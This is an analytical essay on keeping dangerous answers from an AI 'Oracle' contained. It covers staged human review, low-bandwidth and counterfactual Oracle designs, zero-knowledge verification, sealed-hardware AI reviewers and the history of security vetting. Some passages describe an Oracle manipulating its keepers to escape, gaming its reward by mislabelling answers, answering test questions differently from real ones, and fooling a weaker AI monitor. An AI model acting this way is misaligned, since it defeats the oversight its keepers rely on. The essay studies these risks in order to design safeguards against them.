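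### Reading in stages

Not every reviewer needs to read every answer. In staged review, one person reads each answer first, and others read it only if that person is in doubt. Some people thought two studies from early this century could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals later agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and seek outside advice on any that contained it.

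Suppose the first reader is confident about 70 per cent of dangerous answers, and right about 95 per cent of those. She sends the rest to three colleagues, who are each right 80 per cent of the time and decide by majority. If q is 1 per cent, this arrangement contains 92 per cent of dangerous answers with an average of 1.9 readers, compared with 90 per cent for the best ordinary panel, which has seven readers.

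The arrangement depends heavily on the first reader recognising when she is unsure. If she confidently releases the lock answer because it looks like routine engineering, the metallurgist never sees it. The answers she finds hard will often be hard for her colleagues too. If each colleague is right about only 60 per cent of them, the arrangement contains 85 per cent.

An organisation that doesn't trust one person's confidence can ask reviewers to vote one after another and stop when the remaining votes can't change the result. On a panel of three, if the first two agree, the third never reads the answer. The verdicts are the same as in a simultaneous vote, provided later readers don't learn how earlier ones voted. A panel of seven run this way needs an average of 4.9 readers, and it contains 92 per cent of dangerous answers instead of 90. The American declassification system of 1946 did something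 similar, calling in a senior reviewer when the first two people disagreed.

Reviewing answers in stages reduces risk less than it seems to if it only spares people from reading harmless answers, because reading those creates no risk. The usual practice of sending the most worrying answers to more and more people does the most harm, because more people then know the answers that the fewest should know. The organisation should instead have each reviewer immediately withhold any answer they think is dangerous and pass on only the answers they would release.

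Three reviewers working in this order reach the same verdicts as three reviewers who each have a veto, but the first reader stops 80 per cent of dangerous answers, and the average dangerous answer has only 1.24 readers. If q is 1 per cent, the system contains 98 per cent of dangerous answers. It still withholds 49 per cent of harmless ones. To recover some of those, the organisation would have to let somebody reread the withheld answers, and that person could become a new holder of the dangerous ones among them.

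### Not asking

Even the smallest review panel has one member who reads the answer. If nobody asks the question, nobody reads a dangerous answer, but the harmless answers are lost too.

Whether a question is worth asking depends heavily on how often questions of its class produce dangerous answers. Suppose a panel of seven reviews each answer, with reviewers who are right 80 per cent of the time and a q of 1 per cent. If one answer in 100 is dangerous, asking is worthwhile as long as the harm from one escape is less than the good from about 970 harmless answers. If one in ten is dangerous, the limit falls to 88 harmless answers, and if half are dangerous, it falls to about ten. So the organisation could reasonably ask why a lock sticks in the cold but refuse to ask how to open it without a key, even though the answers might be the same.

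Refusing works best when everyone who could ask agrees to wait. If several organisations have capable Oracles, the most optimistic one will decide whether anyone asks, so the curse that affects members of a panel will affect the organisations too. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the work.

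## Can an answer be judged without anyone learning it?

An organisation that asks the Oracle a risky question can still try to keep people from learning the answer. It can limit what the Oracle may output, show each reviewer only part of the answer, prove something about the answer without revealing it, or have a machine review the answer and then erase the machine's memory. Engineers have built versions of most of these methods, but mostly for things much easier to judge than an Oracle's answer.

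### Letting the Oracle output very little

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described two kinds of Oracle that they thought people could safely consult even if the Oracle wanted to escape from its box. They assumed that at least one possible output would get people to let it out, and that the Oracle would find that output. Their low-bandwidth Oracle can therefore choose only from a short list of replies that its keepers believe to be safe. In the extreme case the list is just "yes" and "no", neither of which is likely to persuade anyone to open the box.

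The same restriction slows leaks of secrets. A four-digit alarm code has 10,000 possible values, so an Oracle limited to yes or no would need 14 replies to convey it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers looser limits that allow "undetermined" as a third reply or the first three significant figures of a probability. Conveying the code would take nine replies under the first of these limits and two under the second.

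To use this for review, an organisation could have the Oracle write its full answer about the lock to a file that nobody opens, then ask it whether publishing the file would be dangerous. If the reply is no, the manufacturer gets the file. If it is yes, the organisation deletes the file, and its staff learn only that the Oracle classed the answer as dangerous.

The verdict's reliability then depends on the Oracle's judgement and its incentive to report that judgement honestly. Armstrong and O'Rourke's Oracle gets a reward after people have seen how its reply turned out. If it is asked which company's shares will do best over the next week, its reward depends on where the company it names ends up in the ranking. Where events won't reveal the right reply, as when the Oracle recommends a research project, they suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the Oracle according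 to how much better its choice does.

As with a human panel, nobody learns whether a withheld answer was really dangerous, although a wave of burglaries may show that an answer should not have been released. An Oracle that loses reward only for harmful releases would therefore do best by judging every answer dangerous.

A one-word reply can also be dangerous. A "yes" to "Can a burglar open this lock without a key?" would prompt any competent locksmith to look for the method. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned about a related problem, in which an Oracle makes an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it. If a newspaper printed an Oracle's reply to "Which museum will thieves rob next?", the reply might well come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

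The limit also has to cover all the replies together. In one of their examples, the keepers are confident that any message of up to five bits (five yes-or-no choices) is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes ten bits. If they ask one Oracle for the first half and another for the second, each could supply half of a dangerous message. The keepers can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first reply before asking for the second, but only if half an answer makes sense alone. Secrets can leak in the same way, as when fourteen people each receive a harmless reply and work out the alarm code by sharing them.

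### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, sometimes hides its answer from everyone. It works in four steps:

1. The keepers ask about something they will later be able to measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The Oracle answers. With some small probability, which the Oracle can't influence, the system then "erases" the answer, meaning that no person will ever see it.
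3. If the system has erased the answer, a program waits for the real figure, compares it with the Oracle's prediction and rewards the Oracle for accuracy.
4. If the system has not erased the answer, it shuts the Oracle down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer.

The Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote, so it gains nothing by writing something manipulative. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. In their model, published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the Oracle published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned only from the erased ones.

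This design protects people from manipulation but does very little to stop them from learning dangerous information. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, people read the other 99, including any dangerous ones. The design also suits only questions with a measurable outcome. For example, scoring an erased answer about whether a medical treatment works requires somebody to test the treatment, and scoring an erased method of opening a lock would require a machine to try it.

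A program could also delete any answer it classed as dangerous before a person saw it. The organisation would have to keep these deletions separate from the erasures that earn the Oracle its reward. Otherwise, if rewards were always positive, the Oracle would try to sound dangerous every time to trigger an erasure. If the reward were a penalty for inaccuracy, with zero as the best possible score, the Oracle would do better by making dangerous answers look harmless, because then they would not be scored. Random erasure avoids both problems. A separate filter that runs after the Oracle has shut down would avoid them too, but it would still have to recognise danger, which was the reviewers' job.

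Armstrong and O'Rourke's network was a toy model. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) suggested that chess programs could help test whether counterfactual Oracles are safe and feasible, and hoped that someone would build such programs.

### Showing each reviewer a part

Hiding part of an answer works well when a reviewer can recognise the hazard from the rest. For example, she can tell that a document contains an alarm code even if the four digits are blacked out.

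Splitting an answer among reviewers works badly when the danger comes from a combination of facts. Suppose an organisation cuts an answer about a lock into four sections and appoints six reviewers, one for each possible pair of sections. If the trick depends on facts in the first and last sections, only one reviewer sees both. She learns the trick if she recognises the danger, and nobody else can correct her if she misses it. The organisation is as likely to notice the hazard as it would be with a single reviewer who reads everything, and either way there is one holder.

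A panel that divides an answer among six reviewers needs to give each of them a veto, because a reviewer who was the only one to see a problem would be outvoted. If each reviewer independently objects to one harmless answer in five, the panel blocks 74 per cent of harmless answers, compared with 20 per cent for a single reviewer. If the danger depends on facts from three sections, no reviewer sees enough to object, and the panel releases the answer. Dividing an answer therefore best keeps reviewers from learning it when they also can't tell that it is dangerous. The method is more useful for a long procedure whose purpose is clear from any page but which nobody could carry out without all the pages.

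Abstracts have the same weakness. Also, a person who writes one has to read the answer, and if the Oracle writes it, the reviewers are judging the Oracle's choice of what to mention. "Explains why the lock sticks in cold weather and recommends a different alloy for one part" would be an accurate abstract of the lock answer, and most panels would pass it. An abstract that mentioned the trick would give away the idea. As in clean-room engineering, the method works only if there is something harmless to pass on.

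### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner gets credit for dismantling it, but the owner won't reveal the design. One solution is an "information barrier", a computer that measures the object and shows only a green or a red light. Both sides then have to trust the computer, even though the owner could have rigged it or the inspector could have hidden a recorder in it.

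In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed in 2012 to verify warheads without measuring anything secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without giving them any other information. In the paper's example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number without revealing it.

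1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. Into both buckets of each pair she pours the same large number of marbles, which she picks at random.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets. If the totals are equal, so were the bags.

Bob never learns how many marbles the last pair started with, so the totals reveal almost nothing about the bags. If the bags differ, Alice can cheat only by preparing one uneven pair and hoping Bob leaves it until last, a one-in-ten chance. Repeating the whole procedure cuts her chance to one in a hundred.

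In the physical version, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The warhead's owner, called the host, makes an image of a warhead by passing neutrons through it, much as a hospital makes an X-ray. He then loads a set of detectors with the negative of that image. When the inspector puts an identical warhead in front of them, the new image fills in the negative, and every detector ends up with the same count, as if there had been no object. The inspector sees a uniform image with some random noise.

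The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead, so a host who has a fake warhead and a false negative made to match it can't be sure that the two will be paired. In slides from a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers in *Nature*, rested on calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tested the idea on patterns of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under a hood, in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). The matching pattern gave a flat result, within the expected noise. Three of the four altered patterns stood out clearly. The fourth, in which aluminium replaced a single steel cube, deviated by an amount that a genuine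 item would produce about 13 times in 1,000, and the team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes that small.

The researchers calculated that if a host presents ten items, nine of them fakes, and the test passes a mismatched item one time in ten, the host has at most a 19 per cent chance of passing a single round. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it shows that the principle works but not how well it would work on warheads. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposed another kind of zero-knowledge check, using slower neutrons, on the basis of simulations.

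*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, identifies several weaknesses in the method, including that it shows only that objects match. Every item a host ever declared could be an identical empty container. Somebody must establish by other means that at least one is a real warhead, perhaps by taking it from a missile on active duty, and must then guard it between inspections. The 2017 method also needs a trusted reference.

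They also worried about failed tests. If the object sits slightly out of line, its edges show up in the picture. If the neutron source never switches on, the detectors display the entire negative. Philippe and colleagues saw an advantage in this, since a host who cheats risks exposing his own secrets, but an accident would expose an honest host's secrets too. Marleau and colleagues noted that letting an inspector see such a picture counts as giving her the information, even if she can't keep a copy.

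### Screening orders for DNA

A working system for companies that make DNA to order already compares customers' secret designs with a secret list of known biological hazards, so that the companies can refuse orders that match. Customers don't want outsiders reading their designs, and the keepers of the list don't want to distribute it.

SecureDNA handles both problems by comparing a scrambled order with a scrambled database of hazards. Its software cuts the order into short pieces and disguises them. Separate computers called keyservers help scramble each piece with a secret key, without being able to read it. The software then looks for the scrambled pieces in the database, which is scrambled with the same key. A match means the order contains a listed hazard. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) also describes electronic tokens that let a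 laboratory order hazards its local biosafety authority has approved.

The key matters because scrambling alone doesn't protect anything short. If an organisation published a scrambled four-digit alarm code and the method of scrambling, a thief could scramble all 10,000 possible codes and see which one matched. If scrambling also requires a secret key held by the keyservers, he has to query them for every guess, and they can limit how many he makes. SecureDNA also watches for patterns of matches that suggest somebody is guessing.

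The SecureDNA Foundation launched the system in late 2022. An outside study, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), describes it as the first to combine full privacy with results that users can verify cryptographically, but also found weaknesses. The system does not identify users to the database or the keyservers, so someone could impersonate a user to get around the query limit. Someone could also alter the database's replies without being detected. If the connection's ordinary encryption failed, the orders would stay secret, but none of the system's other guarantees would hold.

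Few people learn anything new from this process, because the experts who compiled the list already knew what was on it and the company learns only that an order matched. The system can find only hazards on the list, their close relatives, and predicted variants that would work the same way. A similar system could check an Oracle's answers for passages that a panel has already withheld, without showing those passages to anyone. But it would have released the lock answer, because nobody had seen the trick before.

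### Why it is harder to prove that something is harmless

Both the warhead check and the DNA check compare something hidden with something that people have already judged. A new answer from an Oracle has nothing to be compared with, so an organisation would have to prove a property of the answer directly, such as "this contains nothing that would help a burglar".

Glaser and colleagues described a version of this for warheads, the attribute approach, in which both sides agree on a list of properties and a device confirms that the warhead has them. Agreeing on meaningful properties is difficult, and once the thresholds are set, the host knows exactly which deceptions will pass. An Oracle trying to get a dangerous answer past a published definition of danger would have the same advantage.

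The main obstacle is the lack of a program that can be trusted to judge whether an answer is harmless, rather than the cryptography. Marleau and colleagues noted that zero-knowledge methods can confirm the result of any computation, although an elaborate one could take hours or days. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a program work on text that stays encrypted throughout. An organisation could therefore in principle prove that a particular program had examined a hidden answer and classed it as harmless. But while it is easy to define when two texts match, nobody has written down exactly what makes a text useful to burglars.

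Proving many small properties of a hidden answer is no substitute for seeing it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a buyer who receives proof that a hidden machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline. He expects a forklift and gets an elephant. The proof was sound, but he hadn't thought to ask whether the machine drinks 40 gallons of water a day or suffers from emotional neglect. A reviewer who can only ask questions about a hidden answer has the same problem. He won't ask whether cold weather loosens a part unless he already suspects that it does.

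The proof can also be an idea hazard. If an organisation proved that a file contains a working method of opening a popular lock, burglars would learn that such a method exists.

If a program matched every passage of an answer to published books, a panel could release the answer with much less worry, and nobody would have to read it first. The remaining risk would be that the answer combined facts that nobody had put together before.

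### A reviewer that forgets

Stephenson and colleagues tried to solve the problem of Arrow's buyer, who can't value information until he has it. They began with John Harrison, the English clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea. To claim a government reward, he had to show officials the design of his clock, and he couldn't take that knowledge back during the decades he spent fighting them for the money.

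Under the NDAI proposal, software agents would negotiate for the two sides inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program even the computer's owner can't look inside. The name combines "AI" with "NDA", a non-disclosure agreement.

1. The seller gives his agent the invention, and the buyer gives hers a budget.
2. Inside the sealed hardware, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent.
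3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller.
5. If either refuses, the hardware deletes everything, and the buyer learns only that there was no deal.

This works even better for an Oracle than for inventions, because an inventor still knows his own secret. The Oracle would write its answer inside the sealed hardware, and an AI reviewer would read it there. Only the verdict would come out, unless it was favourable, in which case the answer would be released too. A sealed review of the lock answer would have left no holders instead of nine.

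An imperfect AI reviewer can still be worth using. With a leak probability of 1 per cent, the best human panel that votes by majority contains only about 90 per cent of dangerous answers. A machine that leaked nothing would match that panel by catching 90 per cent of dangerous answers, provided it raised no more false alarms.

Sealed hardware does leak sometimes, though. Attackers have found ways into such chips, for example by measuring side effects of the computation, and Stephenson and colleagues accept that real ones are not perfectly secure. They suggest dividing the secret among several providers, so that nobody can read it unless k of them cheat together. If each has a chance p of getting caught and each pays a penalty C if anyone is, cheating doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

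kC × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

With a 50 per cent chance of detection, one provider is safe with a secret worth up to C, and three are safe with a secret worth up to 21 times C. (The paper first gives the chance of detection as p^k, which would mean that larger conspiracies are harder to catch. The formula above comes from its final result, which makes more sense.)

This reasoning assumes that the cheats want money and fear the penalty. A foreign government seeking a weapon might not care about either. If a secret is worth more than the limit, Stephenson and colleagues would have the seller disclose only part of it, which brings back the problem of missing context.

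They also checked whether the scheme survives mistakes by the agents. A buyer's agent might offer too much, so the buyer limits its budget. In one of their examples, this limit lets the buyer tolerate errors about 50% larger and still come out ahead. A hazard panel has no similar limit, so if the AI reviewer wrongly releases the lock answer, the whole trick gets out.

### Does the Oracle know it is in a sealed box?

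Agents can use sealed hardware properly only if they can tell that they are in it. Software runs the same way inside and outside, so an AI agent depends on evidence from people or other programs to know where it is. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten language models responded to such evidence. Each model played the agent of an inventor trying to sell an invention, and another model scored how much of the invention the agent disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). They used ten inventions and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs.

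| What the selling agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The prompt described an ordinary computer | 0.30 |
| The prompt described sealed hardware | 0.45 |
| The prompt described sealed hardware, and a check confirmed it | 0.47 |
| The prompt described sealed hardware, and the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. When it succeeded, seven disclosed more, one of them more than twice as much, and three disclosed less, two of them by about 70 per cent. Bottazzi and Park concluded that the models recognise danger reliably but can't reliably confirm safety. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, which depends on secret pacts, AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in a sealed setting.

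If an Oracle doubted the seal and left the sensitive part out of what it showed the AI reviewer, the reviewer might clear an answer it had never fully seen. An Oracle that trusted the seal too easily would also be a problem. An unsupported sentence in the prompt saying that the conversation was sealed raised average disclosure by almost half, so someone who wanted an Oracle's secrets might get some of them just by making that claim.

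None of the 2,000 runs used real sealed hardware, and the checks were simulated. Bottazzi and Park explained that they couldn't have measured disclosure in real sealed hardware, because nobody outside can see what the agents tell each other.

### What the wipe leaves behind

Deleting a session removes the text from one place, but many computer systems also keep logs, backups and error reports. An ordinary AI service that records its conversations would leave the full exchange for any administrator to read. The sealed program therefore has to prevent any copies from being made. Administrators can still damage or disconnect the machine, and someone with physical access may be able to attack the chip. Stephenson and colleagues suggest extra proof of the hardware's location to guard against physical attacks.

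Training can preserve an answer for much longer. If the organisation trained the next version of its reviewer on the current one's sessions, that version might be able to reproduce the lock trick for anyone who asked, and nobody could find the trick in the model and delete it like a file. If people mean to wipe a reviewer, its sessions should never be used for training.

The largest gap is the Oracle itself, because it can work out the answer again after the reviewer has been wiped. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting an Oracle after every run, which prevents some long-term plans but leaves the Oracle just as capable. Anyone who can ask it why the lock sticks in the cold could still learn the trick. Wiping the reviewer therefore protects the answer only while the organisation controls who can ask the question.

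Teaching a machine to recognise dangerous answers also requires people to collect and label examples and write instructions about what to look for, and those people become holders of the information. Their collection would be as sensitive as the guide that Tolman's committee refused to give its reviewers in full. But five people could prepare one collection for a machine that judges 10,000 answers, so the number of holders would no longer grow with the number of answers.

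### Who checks the machine?

An Oracle much cleverer than the AI reviewer might write answers that fool it. Miller and colleagues proposed studying a similar contest in chess, where a weak player gets advice from a much stronger program without knowing whether its goal is to make the player win or lose. They expected a hostile adviser to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several turns later. A lock answer could likewise hide its danger in a detail that matters only to someone who already knows what to look for. Five copies of the same reviewer wouldn't help much, because they would probably all fall for the same trick.

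*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests testing an Oracle by thoroughly checking a random sample of its answers, perhaps a thousand. The testers must choose the sample after the Oracle has answered, because an Oracle that could tell which questions were tests might answer them differently. An organisation could test its AI reviewer in the same way, but its auditors would have to read the sampled answers.

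If 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. If one auditor reads each sampled answer and has a 1 per cent chance of leaking each dangerous one, the expected number of leaked answers is 0.1. For a panel of seven that read everything, it would be between six and seven. But even if the machine caught all ten dangerous answers in the sample, it could still be missing a quarter of dangerous answers overall. To be reasonably sure that it misses fewer than one in 20, the auditors would need to see it catch 59 in a row, so they would have to read more than half of all the dangerous answers.

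The organisation could more safely test whether the machine flags old secrets, such as lock tricks that became public years ago. But if the machine was trained on public text, that text may have included those tricks, and its score would then exaggerate how well it spots new ones.

Some designs send only the doubtful cases to a person. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI assistant handles eleven pages of notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no secrecy marking, and an analyst with a lower clearance wants a summary. In the answer the paper treats as correct, the assistant proposes a marking for each unmarked line, gives its confidence, leaves these lines out of the summary and refers them to a human classifier. If an Oracle's answers were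 handled this way, people would read fewer of them, but those would often be the subtle ones, which human reviewers also find hardest.

People outside the organisation may not trust the machine's verdict either. Marleau and colleagues observed that a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who took part in it, while in arms control other governments want to be convinced too. The lock manufacturer would have a similar complaint, because it would receive a refusal without reasons, nobody would have watched the process, and the answer would no longer exist.

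The organisation could allow appeals by keeping withheld answers sealed for a time and asking a person to read any that somebody disputes. If the machine withholds 90 of the 100 dangerous answers and 330 harmless ones, about one in five of the 420 sealed answers is dangerous. If all 420 were appealed to the same person, that person would read all 90 dangerous answers.

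## How are reviewers chosen, bound and watched, and what do AI developers do?

Even if a machine judges most of an Oracle's answers, people still have to prepare the machine's examples, audit its verdicts and hear appeals. Governments have long had to decide whom to trust with secrets, and an organisation setting up a review panel would probably start by copying their methods. AI developers have already copied some of these methods, though mostly to protect the models and less to control the people who read their output.

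*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) sets out the principles behind these methods. Martin once ran the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They argue that preventing a betrayal is better than catching the culprit afterwards, that people who mean harm adapt to the defences they meet, and that no single measure is enough.

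They also admit that many of the methods rest on limited evidence. Practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs that someone is about to betray an employer. Personality tests help only a little, because traits such as narcissism are linked to only a slightly higher risk. The public record is also lopsided, because newspapers report on spies who get through the checks but not on would-be spies deterred by them.

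### Checks before anyone reads

Vetting is the investigation that comes before a clearance. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had concerns about Fuchs, but he got his wartime clearance partly because his friend Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited him to the British project, vouched for him. In April 1950, a month after Fuchs's conviction, Prime Minister Clement Attlee set up a committee to design stricter vetting.

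*What did you do to them Klaus?* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes the result, which officials called positive vetting. It was a more thorough investigation of the people in about 1,000 sensitive posts, and ministers accepted it that November. Kassimeris and Price think nobody can know whether it kept any spies out, because MI5 could sometimes prove that a person was a Soviet agent but could never prove that he wasn't. Ronnie Reed, an MI5 officer, thought the only way to be certain of a man was to watch him continuously and check all his letters and telephone calls, which he called impracticable.

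Vetting also fails when information doesn't reach the people who need it. In 1942 the FBI searched the Oklahoma home of the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, found numerous communist books and pamphlets, and told a British security office in America. Apparently because of administrative errors, MI5 didn't hear about the search until July 1950, when Pontecorvo was working at Harwell. MI5 took no further action because he was about to move to a university post. He fled to the Soviet Union that September.

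Even perfect vetting at appointment would miss most betrayals. According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned against their organisations after joining, and few joined with hostile intentions. Vetting is therefore better at stopping someone like Fuchs than a loyal reviewer who turns after personal trouble ten years later.

Stricter checks also reject more loyal people. Suppose a check at Los Alamos had caught three of the four known spies and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the other 3,000 or so technical staff. It would have excluded about 150 loyal people to stop three spies, and a wartime laboratory that badly needed specialists might well have refused to use it.

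### Lists, second persons and surveillance

An organisation can record everything a cleared reviewer reads. The record helps investigators after a leak, though it doesn't prevent one. In 1949, investigators were looking for the source in the British mission who had passed on documents in 1944. MI5 quickly narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls and intercepted both men's letters and telephone calls.

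So the list worked, but five years late, and half the people on the shortlist were innocent. A panel of five would be an even easier list to investigate. If its answer leaked, four innocent members might be investigated for years along with the leaker, or all five might be if the minute-taker had leaked it. But a reviewer who knows there would be only five suspects has a strong reason not to leak.

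A two-person rule requires two people to take part in any sensitive step. It suits physical acts such as opening a safe or copying a file. Two reviewers who read the lock answer together could stop each other from photographing it, but neither could stop the other from describing it to a locksmith the next day. The rule also fails if the two collude. Friends recruited some of the spies in Herbig's study, which is a reason to change the pairs often.

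Continuous checks look for changes in people the organisation already trusts. Late in 1946 Henry Arnold, Harwell's security officer, told MI5 he had concerns about Fuchs, and MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947. It found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet handlers. MI5 also intercepted the letters of Fuchs's innocent friend Peierls at about the same time and found nothing, so its surveillance did not distinguish between the two men.

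Spies have also gone undetected for years under routine supervision. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who worked with secret codes, spied for about twenty years before his arrest in 1985. Outrage over his case led to an official commission, which recommended research into how the military chooses and supervises people with access to secrets. That recommendation led to the creation of the centre that published Herbig's study. Thirty years later, the centre's researchers could describe spies in detail, but that is easier than predicting who will become one.

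Martin and Mercer also list newer tools, including software that flags unusual behaviour on a computer network and software that stops data from leaving it. These help against someone who copies documents, but not against a reviewer who describes the lock trick from memory.

### After the reviewer leaves

In an exit interview, an employer can remind a departing reviewer of her obligations, collect her papers and ask whether she has any complaints. The interview is also a good time to cancel her access. Martin and Mercer point out that people who change jobs within an organisation often keep their old access rights, so their access grows over time. They add that employees also retain what they have learned, which an employer cannot take back, as the case of the retired sailor Robert Hoffman showed.

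The employer then relies on a secrecy agreement that lasts for life. The agreement gives an honest holder a clear rule and makes it easier to punish a dishonest one. It has little effect on someone who has moved beyond the reach of the courts, as Pontecorvo did. Enforcing it can also do more damage, because a prosecutor may have to discuss the secret in court.

Some agreements require the holder to show a manuscript to officials before publishing it. This helps honest authors, who may no longer be sure which of their ideas came from a secret file, but it doesn't stop an author who doesn't submit. Whoever checks the manuscripts has to know what the review panel withheld, so the organisation needs at least one informed official for as long as any former reviewer may still publish. The official's deletions can also give information away. If he crosses out one paragraph about cold weather in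 a history of locks, the author's editor will know which part was sensitive, much as the court case against *The Progressive* helped its readers identify what mattered in the article.

### What suspicion did to Fuchs's colleagues

Tighter security after a leak falls mostly on people who didn't leak anything. After Fuchs was arrested, Peierls's wife, Genia, wrote to Fuchs in prison that other scientists would be suspected even by their own friends, "because if you could, why not they". Kassimeris and Price used MI5's files to find out what happened to some of those scientists.

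| Scientist | Why officials were interested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rudolf Peierls | He was Fuchs's friend and former employer, and had a Russian wife | American officials objected to him, and in 1957 Harwell stopped showing him classified papers. He resigned as a consultant and returned in 1963 |
| Herbert Skinner | He was Fuchs's boss, and his wife, Erna, had been Fuchs's mistress and had communist friends | MI5 had Arnold press him to cancel a visit to Erna's sick father in New York, and kept a file on the couple until at least 1953 |
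| Boris Davison | His parents lived in the Soviet Union | MI5 read his post and questioned his friends. He had to leave Harwell for a university in 1953, and the *Daily Express* reported it |
| Eric Burhop | He planned to visit the Soviet Union with a delegation | The government cancelled his passport in 1951, then gave him a new one on condition that he consulted the Foreign Office before visiting the Soviet bloc |

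Almost everyone who dealt with Davison thought he was loyal. He had told MI5 that Soviet police once tried to recruit him as an informer and that he had refused, and he shared his family's letters with the authorities. Fuchs, interviewed in prison, said that Davison was probably the most trustworthy person at Harwell. Attlee knew MI5 was worried that Moscow might put pressure on Davison through his parents, and took personal responsibility for keeping him at Harwell, but the next government eased him out.

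By 1964 the government had moved twelve civil servants and atomic scientists from their posts because they were foreign-born, had relatives behind the Iron Curtain, or both. The *Daily Express* reported in 1953 that Harwell would recruit only British-born scientists with British parents. A rule like that would have kept out Fuchs, but also Peierls, a founder of British atomic research, and it wouldn't have kept out the British physicist Nunn May.

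Pressure may even have caused a defection. Pontecorvo later said that the witch-hunts and the pressure of vetting had prompted him to defect, though he had an obvious reason to blame other people. Kassimeris and Price note that no evidence has ever emerged that he passed on secrets before he left. If he hadn't, the security measures pushed a loyal or half-loyal holder, with everything he remembered, to the government they were meant to keep him from. An organisation that begins to doubt a former reviewer should consider this risk before it puts pressure on him.

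British officials were gentler than their American counterparts, and Kassimeris and Price think the British suspicions were understandable. Even so, an expert who had seen what happened to Davison might reasonably decline to join a panel. Losing such experts matters because a panel's quality depends heavily on its members. Three reviewers who are each right 90 per cent of the time and each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking would contain 94 per cent of dangerous answers by majority vote. If stricter vetting halved the chance of a leak but drove away the best judges, leaving three who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the panel would contain only 88 per cent.

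### When the panel itself does wrong

Secrecy rules that keep a dangerous answer from spreading can also shield people who misuse it. The chair of the lock panel might own shares in the manufacturer and withhold the answer from householders to protect the share price. A government might have an answer withheld as too dangerous and then quietly build what it describes. The reviewers would be among the few people who knew, and they would have promised not to talk.

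Leaking has become legally riskier in the United States. Herbig counts leaks to the public as one of five types of espionage. Classic espionage, which means passing controlled defence information to a foreign government, made up 95 per cent of the cases in her study that began in the 1980s but 78 per cent of those that began after 1990. She attributes the change to the authorities' growing readiness to treat the other types as espionage. A reviewer who told a newspaper about the chair's shares, and described the lock trick to explain why they mattered, might find herself in the same legal category as somebody who had sold the trick.

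Martin and Mercer recommend confidential channels through which staff can report a colleague who is behaving strangely. These channels take complaints about individuals to the organisation, so they don't help when the organisation itself is the problem. Whitehurst complained repeatedly to his superiors at the FBI before he went public.

Part of the conflict goes away if the agreement forbids reviewers to disclose the content of an answer but lets them report misconduct. A reviewer can usually report that the chair had a financial interest, or that the panel ignored its own release rule, without revealing the answer. But if she complains that the panel withheld something harmless or released something deadly, nobody can judge the complaint without reading the answer. Even when a complaint leaves out the content, the public learns from it that there is an answer worth arguing about.

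For those cases the organisation could appoint an independent official, outside the management, who may read any answer a reviewer complains about. This adds a holder but may still reduce the risk of a leak. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, half of it for reasons of conscience, and that having the official prevents half of the leaks made for those reasons. Each reviewer's chance falls to 0.75 per cent. Even if the official reads every answer and is as likely to leak as a reviewer, the chance that at least one of the six leaks is 4.4 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for the five reviewers alone. The arrangement depends on reviewers believing that the official can change something. Otherwise they will go to the newspapers anyway, and the official will only add to the number of people who could leak.

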